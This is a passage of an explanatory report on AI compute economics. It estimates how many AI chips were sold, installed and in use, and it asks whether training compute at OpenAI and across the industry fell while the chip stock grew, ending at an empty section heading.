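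Owners build solar farms to generate electricity, not to store value. They lose income when a farm stands idle, but they may have to wait for new customers or power lines before they can run it fully. Microsoft was in a similar position with its AI chips in 2025. Solar is only a partial precedent for chip stocks rising while training compute falls, because it shows unused capacity but not a fall in total electricity generated.

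Solar farms also differ from chips in two ways. Meters record how much electricity a solar farm supplies, but no public meter records how much training a chip has done. And a solar farm can only make electricity, while a chip can switch between training and inference. A fleet of chips is more like a factory that can switch its machines from one product to another, because output of the first product can fall while every machine keeps running.

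## How much of the chip stock is running, and on what?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e. The amount that was running is far less certain. Epoch AI estimates 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two, but neither figure comes from counting chips in data centres.

### Chips sold

The total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI estimates how each quarter's revenue splits among chip models, mostly from what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each model's revenue by its reported price to estimate the number sold. If a model sells for $30,000 and brings in $3 billion, for example,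 Nvidia has sold about 100,000 of them.

For most of the database's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, because Nvidia has sometimes disclosed how many chips it shipped. The Amazon figures are the least reliable, because they depend on indirect evidence and a few analysts.

The database's total includes chips that owners have retired, but this matters little while the stock grows so fast. The stock tripled during 2025, so only a third of the capacity at the end of the year was more than a year old. If owners had scrapped a tenth of that older capacity, the total would be about 3% too high.

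The total also leaves out chips the sellers still hold. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, according to Epoch AI.

### Chips owned

Epoch AI divides the chips among owners by starting from Nvidia's statements that about half of its data centre revenue comes from "hyperscalers", the giant cloud and internet companies. It splits that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending on equipment and buildings. This check led Epoch AI to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue to about 13%. Keeping the 11% share that analysts gave Meta in 2024 would have meant that a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia in 2025, despite the AI boom.

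Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are simpler to account for, because through 2025 each company kept the chips it designed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

Smuggling creates more uncertainty about where chips are than about how many there are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server makers and small cloud companies elsewhere in Asia. Nvidia had already recorded those chips as sold, so the world total includes them.

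Smuggled chips make a large difference to the Chinese total, however. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in the chip newsletter *Weekly*. Adding them gives 1.5 to 2.8 million, or 7% to 14% of the world's stock. The latest estimate, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, falls within that range. They report that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

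### From sold to running

Epoch AI estimates how many chips are running by assuming a delay between sale and installation. If every chip takes one quarter to install, the chips running at the end of December are those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If installation takes two quarters, they are those sold by the end of June, about 12 million. The gap of 4 or 8 million H100e between chips sold and chips running therefore comes from the assumed delay, not from a count of uninstalled chips.

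Epoch AI acknowledges in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that detailed evidence on these delays is lacking. Its main reference point is one company, CoreWeave, which sped up its installations during 2025. If all owners had needed only the five weeks that Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave at the end of that year, more than 18 million H100e would have been running. Epoch AI also tracks individual large data centres, but they hold a minority of the world's chips, so that data cannot replace the assumption.

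Using the same delay for every chip can also give the wrong answer. To extend an example from Epoch AI, suppose that owners store two-thirds of chips for a year before installing them and install the rest immediately, while the stock triples every year. If 20 million H100e have been sold, owners installed 6.7 million of them immediately. Another 4.4 million, two-thirds of the 6.7 million sold by a year earlier, have since come out of storage, so about 11 million are running. An analyst who applied the typical delay of a year to every chip would count only 6.7 million.

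Delays also vary between chip generations. In early 2025, racks of Nvidia's new GB200 chips overheated, and some cloud companies waited months to use servers they had already received. An unusually small share of the stock was therefore running in the first half of that year.

Strong chip sales are some indirect evidence that the gap does not keep widening. A company that cannot install its chips will eventually stop ordering more, so strong sales suggest that buyers have not recently faced a severe bottleneck. Epoch AI makes this argument but allows that buyers may order chips they cannot yet install to secure their place in the queue, though they can afford to do so only for a while.

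CoreWeave has disclosed more than most owners. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, of which 781,000 were deployed and the other 8% or so were waiting for power. This gap is also modelled, based on the company's plans for early 2026 and the assumed five weeks. The deployed figure has better support because it is consistent with CoreWeave's revenue. Renting out its installed chips 80% of the time at typical prices would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company earned $5.1 billion. So CoreWeave probably found customers for most of its installed chips, though those customers may have left some idle.

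### The five largest developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
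| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The word "users" is a little misleading because Epoch AI counts a chip as used if the developer has it available. It does not model how much of the time the chip runs, so the table would include a chip that OpenAI rents and leaves idle.

The estimates also differ in quality. OpenAI's is the best supported because the company disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI divides that power among generations of Nvidia chips in line with Nvidia's sales. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e, so GB200s provide roughly three-quarters more capacity per megawatt. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing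 gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from power.

DeepMind's figure depends on more assumptions. Google owned about 4.98 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of this capacity was running and that DeepMind had 46% of the running capacity, which gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100e. The share running could be from 55% to 88%, and DeepMind's share of the running capacity could be from 32% to 67%.

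Epoch AI bases its Anthropic figure mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Meta, it has to guess how the company splits its chips between its AI laboratory and recommender systems. Only the SpaceXAI figure comes mostly from specific data centres, the Colossus sites in Memphis. The documentation gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e.

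The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the compute that was running if installation took one quarter, or about half if it took two. A longer installation delay shrinks the world's running stock, but it also lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta.

### What the other chips do

On the one-quarter assumption, the other developers, companies and governments had about 10 million H100e running. Epoch AI's estimates cover only part of this total. Google had about 1.8 million H100e running outside DeepMind, for cloud customers and its own products. Meta had about 0.8 million outside its AI laboratory, mostly for recommender systems. Microsoft may have used up to 0.4 million to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Tesla reported having 120,000 H100e for training, mainly to develop self-driving cars.

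These uses come to at most 3.2 million H100e. The true sum is lower because Anthropic is a Google cloud customer, and its chips are already counted in the table of developers. At least two-thirds of the remainder is therefore unexplained. Epoch AI suggests that smaller developers of language models use some of it, as do companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Other chips train and run models for images, video, biology and robotics.

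Much of this work is training in the ordinary sense. Recommender systems have to learn from new data, and Meta trains some of its own on thousands of chips. But the best-known lists of training runs focus on large general-purpose models, so outsiders may not count any of the compute from a chip used all year to train recommenders, even though the chip is part of the stock.

### The picture in late 2026

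The stock has grown a lot since these estimates. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If this trend held from the roughly 4 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025, companies sold another 19 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 39 million by the end of September. About 31 million of this would be running if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and about 25 million if they take two quarters. These figures are extrapolated from a rounded starting point, and the real totals could easily be several million higher or lower.

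The developers have grown quickly too, though no new table covers all five. SpaceX's Colossus sites reached about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, including the part it rents to Anthropic. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its reported cloud computing bill for all of 2025 was $6.8 billion.

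### Unplugged, idle or inefficient

News reports about "unused" chips often mix up three different problems.

Unplugged chips, which have no power or aren't installed yet, lower *a*, the operational share in the accounting identity. Their owners need electricity, a building or more time to put them to use.

An idle chip has power but no job to run, perhaps because a data centre has too few customers or a developer has finished one job and not started the next. Idle chips reduce *s*, the training share. Their owners can put them to use within hours if there is demand.

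An inefficient chip is busy but achieves a low MFU, which lowers *u*. Nobody else can use the chip, and the remedy is better software, better networking or different work.

All three can produce the same headline number. Here are three invented fleets, each of which achieves 11% of its theoretical peak:

| Fleet | Chips installed | Time busy | MFU while busy | Share of peak achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
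| Mostly unplugged | 27.5% | 100% | 40% | 11% |
| Mostly idle | 100% | 27.5% | 40% | 11% |
| Busy but inefficient | 100% | 100% | 11% | 11% |

Even "utilization" is ambiguous. Monitoring software commonly reports it as the share of time a chip is running any program at all, and the third fleet is at 100% by that measure.

### Microsoft's missing accelerators

In August 2026, the *Guardian* reported from internal company documents that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed in mid-2026. This was fewer than outsiders had estimated. Microsoft rejected the newspaper's estimates as inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). Microsoft does not disclose how many chips it owns, so outsiders cannot check either account.

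The comparison would be hard to interpret even if the number were right. The outside estimates came from Microsoft's publicly discussed data centre capacity. Dividing that capacity by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips the buildings could hold. If Microsoft has installed fewer, its buildings may not be full, or they may use more of their power for ordinary servers and cooling than analysts assumed. Neither would mean that Microsoft has chips it hasn't plugged in. Finding those would require comparing the chips installed with the chips bought.

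By a rough estimate, Microsoft's 2.2 million installed accelerators provide about 80% of the computing power it had bought by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so Microsoft's share would be about 2.7 million. If its stock then grew as fast as the world's, it reached about 4.3 million by the middle of 2026. CoreWeave's installed chips averaged about 1.6 H100e each at the end of 2025. If Microsoft's averaged the same, its installed accelerators come to about 3.5 million H100e.

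A one-quarter installation delay would produce about the same share. The calculation ignores Microsoft's AMD chips and its own designs, and a different mix of chips would change the result considerably. But the calculation shows that 2.2 million installed accelerators could be normal. The best evidence of unplugged chips at Microsoft is still Nadella's 2025 remark about chips he could not plug in.

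### China's empty data centres

In March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. It took the figure from two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. Many later articles that cite the figure rely on the same claim.

The figure is an upper limit ("up to") and covers only newly built capacity in China. It also does not define "unused". The accompanying reporting mainly described idle capacity. Investors had rushed to build data centres, often in remote regions with cheap land and electricity, and then could not find enough customers. Many of the sites suited large training runs, but demand was moving towards inference, for which companies prefer data centres close to their users.

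The figure is also old, dating from the rush for H20s in early 2025. Chinese holdings, not counting smuggled chips, grew from about 244,000 H100e at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025. Much of China's current capacity therefore did not exist when the two outlets made their estimate. The data for 2026 cover how many chips have reached China, not how many are working.

Even if the claim is true, it matters much more for China than for the world. If 80% of all the capacity that Chinese companies added in 2024 and 2025 had been unused, the idle capacity would have been about 730,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of the world's chip stock at the end of 2025, and smaller than the uncertainty about installation delays.

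### xAI's 11%

Press reports put xAI's MFU at about 11% on some 500,000 GPUs. That chip count is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus sites had about 450,000 GPUs online by April 2026, nearly half of them from the H100's older generation.

If the 11% figure really is MFU, it measures how efficiently busy chips were working, so it doesn't show that xAI was using only 55,000 of its 500,000 chips. At a more typical 40%, xAI could have done the same work with about 140,000 chips. The other 360,000 represent lost efficiency, and xAI couldn't have lent them to anyone else without first improving its software.

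A single percentage also doesn't show how it was calculated. If xAI trained in 16-bit arithmetic but the calculation used the chips' 8-bit peak, the MFU against the 16-bit peak would be about 22%. The average may also include reinforcement learning and inference, which would lower it. And if it covers the whole fleet around the clock, it mixes idle time with inefficiency and is not strictly MFU.

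Even with those reservations, 11% would be low for pre-training. A new cluster might start with a low MFU and improve as engineers fix its faults. If xAI raised its MFU from 11% to 33%, its training compute would triple without any new chips, and an outsider who counted chips would see no change.

### How can there be a shortage?

While these reports circulated, customers were struggling to get compute. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Sevilla estimated the world's inference capacity in *Is a compute crunch coming?* and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had more demand than it could serve in mid-2026, even after adding a gigawatt of capacity in one quarter. According to eWeek, Microsoft said it quickly found paying customers for the new capacity.

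Part of the shortage comes from how companies allocate chips, which leaves some customers unable to get chips that others are using. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Microsoft was giving chips to Copilot, its own AI assistant, before Azure customers. *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* (Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo) found that cloud companies were diverting GPUs to their internal teams and largest customers, while even well-funded startups struggled to rent any.

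Chips can sit unplugged during a shortage, because a lack of power can cause both. Customers cannot rent a chip that has no electricity, however many chips the cloud company owns.

Low MFU can make a chip shortage worse, because a company running at 11% MFU needs more chips to do the same work and has none to rent out while its jobs are running. It can still decide that another company would use the hardware better, as SpaceX apparently did when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

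Idle chips are harder to explain, since their owner could rent them out and would earn more as prices rose. Chips can still sit idle if they are too old, too far from users or too poorly connected for the customers who want compute, which is roughly what the reports from China described. Others sit idle because renters hoard them.

The rise in rental prices during 2026 is therefore good evidence that few powered, modern chips sat idle on the open market. It is much weaker evidence about chips that were waiting for electricity. It is no evidence about MFU, because customers pay the same hourly price whether a chip reaches 11% or 40% of its peak.

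## Has training compute fallen while the chip stock grew?

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. During the same year, the stock of chips that OpenAI rents grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents. So OpenAI's training compute probably fell while its chip stock grew, if "training compute" means the final run behind a company's flagship model rather than all the compute used to develop models. There is much less evidence for the industry as a whole.

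### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Each whole-numbered generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5. The comparison covers only the final training runs.

OpenAI has published neither total, but outsiders can estimate GPT-4.5's from the hardware. In a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, 40,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 running for 165 days about 5.6 × 10^26. A middle case of 63,000 chips for 122 days gives about 2.6 × 10^26.

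GPT-5's total is harder to estimate because OpenAI has not said how large the model is or how much post-training it had. If its pre-training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for the earlier GPT-4o, its post-training would have had to take over four times as much, another 2.1 × 10^26, to match the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, from late 2024, Epoch AI assumed that post-training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. Post-training compute was growing very fast, and the share could have been much higher by the summer of 2025, so a fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is likely but not certain.

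The growth in chips is much less doubtful. The 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 starts at 1.25 million H100e, more than three times the median for a year earlier. These year-end estimates don't quite match the training dates, since GPT-4.5's run probably lasted from May to September 2024. If the fleet grew at a steady rate within each year, it had about 200,000 H100e in mid-2024 and about 820,000 in mid-2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out. On that assumption, training GPT-4.5 used about a third of the fleet. By the end of 2025, the whole fleet could have repeated the run in less than five days.

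### How a better model needed less compute

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then began building reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Developers found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, while adding far less to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance, though the estimate comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

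Epoch AI illustrates the saving in dollars. If a model like GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, a developer using the new techniques could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. A developer that spends some of the savings on further post-training gets a better model and still uses less compute.

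This explains how OpenAI could do it, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the experiments and the training data. In reinforcement learning the model has to attempt every task, and each attempt is slower and more expensive with a larger model, so testing new methods is too. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, which gave OpenAI a reason to avoid a long delay.

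OpenAI was short of chips too. If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them for experiments and customers. A hundredfold increase every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, and OpenAI's fleet was growing only about fourfold.

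The compute saving could not last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Tripling it from there would double the compute used for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

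Whether GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI points out that a larger model can generate synthetic data for training a smaller one, and asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the larger model's training compute. If GPT-4.5 generated training data for GPT-5 and all of GPT-4.5's training compute were included, GPT-5's total would necessarily be higher than GPT-4.5's.

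### OpenAI's R&D compute

OpenAI's R&D compute rose while the final training run for its flagship model shrank. In 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference, so R&D made up 74% of the total. For 2025, Epoch AI reports projected R&D spending of about $9 billion. In its data on chip users, the 2025 split between R&D and inference is roughly even.

The $5 billion figure is partly a guess. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but it was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. If OpenAI spread it over four years, the full cost was $4 billion and 2024 R&D spending was $7 billion, still less than in 2025.

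The fleet figures give a better idea of the compute itself. The average fleet in the table assumes steady growth within each year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fleet (H100e) | 214,000 | 900,000 | 4.2 times |
| R&D share | 74% | about 50% | down by about a third |
| Fleet used for R&D (H100e) | about 158,000 | about 450,000 | 2.8 times |
| R&D spending | $5 billion | $9 billion | 1.8 times |

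R&D's share of the fleet fell by about a third, but the fleet more than quadrupled, so the part used for R&D still grew. It would have shrunk only if R&D's share had dropped below 18%.

Spending grew less than the R&D fleet partly because chip performance became cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the 1.8-fold increase in spending by 1.49 gives 2.7, close to the 2.8 in the table. This is only rough support, because OpenAI rents its chips and rents don't follow purchase prices exactly.

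Lower utilization could have cancelled the increase, but only if it dropped to little more than a third of its 2024 level. The most likely cause would be the shift to reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilization for pre-training and give two ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At the middle of the first range, even a complete switch from pre-training to reinforcement learning would not have lowered utilization enough. At the middle of the second, OpenAI would have had to raise reinforcement learning's share of its R&D chip time from zero in 2024 to about three-quarters.

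Spending on inference grew even faster. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If $9 billion of that went to R&D, about $7 billion was left for inference, almost four times the 2024 figure. The $7 billion excludes most of the compute that Microsoft and other cloud companies used to run OpenAI's models for their own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add 25% to OpenAI's total compute. Including it would lower R&D's share to about 40% without changing the amount of R&D.

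R&D compute has probably kept growing in 2026. If OpenAI spends the $50 billion it planned for compute this year, its spending on R&D compute will exceed 2025's unless R&D's share of the total falls below 18%. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. If just over 40% of that went to R&D, Anthropic spent as much on R&D compute in that quarter as in all of 2025.

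Inference and R&D compute are also becoming harder to separate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Running these agents is inference, even when they are used for research, so a company that records this compute only as inference will understate its R&D compute.

### How much goes to final runs?

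Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. OpenAI's final runs cost about $480 million, more than the combined R&D compute spending of MiniMax ($141 million) and Z.ai ($216 million) over twelve months.

The two Chinese companies' filings gave only the R&D totals. To estimate what the final runs cost, Denain and Wu took the training FLOP of each released model and converted it into chip time:

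cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s, which have the same peak 16-bit performance as the H100, needs about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilization. That costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu varied both the utilization and the price, which ranged from $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values to estimate the uncertainty in the result. They also compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, since developers pay for the compute before the model comes out.

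The R&D totals are also incomplete. Z.ai's figure covers the computing services it bought but not the hardware it owns, so final training runs probably accounted for less than 12.3% of its true R&D spending.

Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments lose chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. For example, if final runs take 10% of spending at 40% utilization and everything else achieves 20% utilization, final runs account for 18% of the FLOP.

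Each of the three estimates covers a single period, so none shows a change over time. They do suggest that OpenAI could have spent less on final runs in 2025 than in 2024, even though its R&D spending almost doubled. At $2 per chip-hour, GPT-4.5 cost about $370 million in the middle case, around three-quarters of what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024. If OpenAI trained nothing of that size with its 2025 budget, its spending on final runs may have fallen. For that to happen, final runs would have had to take up less than about 5% of the $9 billion.

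### Did GPT-6 use more?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had predicted for GPT-6. At the launch briefing, OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called Astra the company's largest-scale training run (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Clark said that OpenAI had pre-trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company had never before trained on more than 100,000 GPUs (summarised by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*).

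Clark and Brockman gave a number of chips, not a number of FLOP, and "largest-scale" could refer to the chips alone. But a run on that many modern chips passes GPT-4.5 quickly. If OpenAI used 100,000 GB200s, each with about 2.5 times the H100's peak, they would perform about 10^20 useful FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. The time they would need to reach various totals is:

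| Total | Time on 100,000 GB200s |
|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP (middle estimate for GPT-4.5) | 1 month |
| 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP (high estimate for GPT-4.5) | just over 2 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | almost 4 months |

GPT-4.5's training run probably lasted at least three months. If Astra's pre-training also lasted three months, it took about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, and reinforcement learning would add to that. Astra would have used less compute than GPT-4.5 only if OpenAI had stopped training very early or used the chips very inefficiently. So the drop in training compute for OpenAI's flagship models with GPT-5 looks temporary.

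### The largest known runs

The record of large training runs shows no fall, but it has become much less complete since early 2025:

| Model | Release | Final-run compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | over 10^26 FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, if pre-training took three months on 100,000 GB200s |

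The GPT-4 figure assumes 40% utilization and relies on leaked data, reported by Transformer, suggesting that about 25,000 A100s ran for 90 to 100 days. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still lists the training run for Grok 4, also from xAI, as the largest known. The summary is partly out of date, since it also lists a site with 700,000 H100e as the largest data centre, and Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million. "Largest known" means the largest run that outsiders have been able to estimate. Astra's run was probably larger, but it isn't counted because there is no FLOP figure for it.

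Much of the apparent plateau since Grok 4 therefore comes from developers not disclosing their training compute. Epoch AI had to infer the compute of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, from its benchmark scores, and it calls its figure for the later Claude Opus 4 speculative. It acknowledges that it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Its earlier projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is also hard to check, because its counts include only models whose compute someone can estimate.

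Non-disclosure probably doesn't explain all of the apparent slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the record for the largest training run had grown at that rate from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s would need more than a year to do that much computation in 16-bit arithmetic, or about six months in 8-bit. The largest runs have therefore been growing more slowly than fivefold a year, unless OpenAI used far more than 100,000 chips or another developer has done a much larger run without disclosing it.

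Growth in training compute had slowed earlier among the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest runs kept growing, but they did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute and did not clearly beat its rivals. Training compute therefore grew much more slowly among the best models than among the largest ones.

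### Chips and training across the industry

The computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate Epoch AI gives for the compute used in frontier training runs. Taken at face value, these figures mean that training compute has grown faster than chip sales, unlike cash payments, which fell while the stock of banknotes grew.

But the two rates cover different periods. The training trend starts in 2020 and includes few recent closed models, while chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 before slowing. If Astra's pre-training took 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run grew by about half in the 14 months after Grok 4. If the capacity sold each quarter grew 2.5-fold a year, it nearly tripled in that time. The largest run would then still have grown, but more slowly than the supply of chips.

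Longer runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that training time at the frontier has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. Without the contribution from longer runs, training compute would still grow, but by about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

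The size of the largest run is a poor guide to how much training the whole industry does. About 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming installation took one quarter. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, they could have completed a run the size of Grok 4's in about 22 hours. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete that many each month. A developer could double its number of GPT-4-scale runs, or run many more experiments, without exceeding the record for the largest run.

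Nobody has measured the industry's total training compute. The chip stock tripled in 2025, so training compute could have fallen only if the product of three factors shrank by more than two-thirds: the share of chips in operation, the share of their compute used for training, and utilization. At OpenAI, the R&D share of compute fell by about a third, but R&D compute still rose strongly. OpenAI had only about a tenth of the world's running chips, so the trend could have been different elsewhere, but there is no evidence of a collapse in training at other companies.

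### Colossus 1 changes hands

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to lease all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI built to train Grok. The site has over 220,000 GPUs and a power capacity of 300 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at around 300,000 H100 equivalents and reports that Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

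Anthropic said it would use the new capacity mainly to serve Claude customers, which would let it raise their usage limits. The cluster had trained xAI's models and would now run Claude. The number of chips stayed the same, and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, still owned them.

Analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, think the mix of chips was part of the reason. They report that Colossus 1 combines about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a large training run, chips work through each step together, so the faster ones wait for the slowest. Inference doesn't need the whole cluster to work in step, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from outside analysts. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports that the site had more capacity than Grok's users needed.

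The lease probably reduced training at Colossus 1, but that doesn't mean xAI trained less overall. Mirae Asset says xAI had already moved its main training work to Colossus 2. If Colossus 1 had been running at the 11% utilization that the press reported for xAI, its 300,000 H100e did no more training than 82,500 H100e would at 40% utilization. Those 82,500 H100e equal about 6% of Colossus 2's present capacity. Even if Colossus 2 also ran at only 11%, xAI could replace the lost training with a fifth of the site, although Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2.

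Training at Anthropic may even have increased, because Anthropic can use other chips for training once Colossus 1 takes over some of its customer inference. We therefore can't tell whether the world's training compute rose or fell just from knowing that 300,000 H100e switched from training to inference.

### A verdict for each meaning

| Meaning of "training compute" | Did it fall while the chip stock grew? |
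|---|---|
| Final run of OpenAI's flagship | Probably yes, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra probably reversed the fall. |
| All of OpenAI's final runs | Possibly in 2025, but no estimate covers that year. |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | No. It probably almost tripled between 2024 and 2025. |
| Final runs as a share of R&D spending | Unknown. Each company's estimate covers only one period. |
| Largest run in the industry | No sign of a fall, but it may have grown more slowly than chip sales since mid-2025. |
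| All training across the industry | Probably not, though nobody has measured it. |
| Training at Colossus 1 | Probably yes at the site, but not necessarily at xAI or in the world. |

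## Which rules count chips, and which count training?

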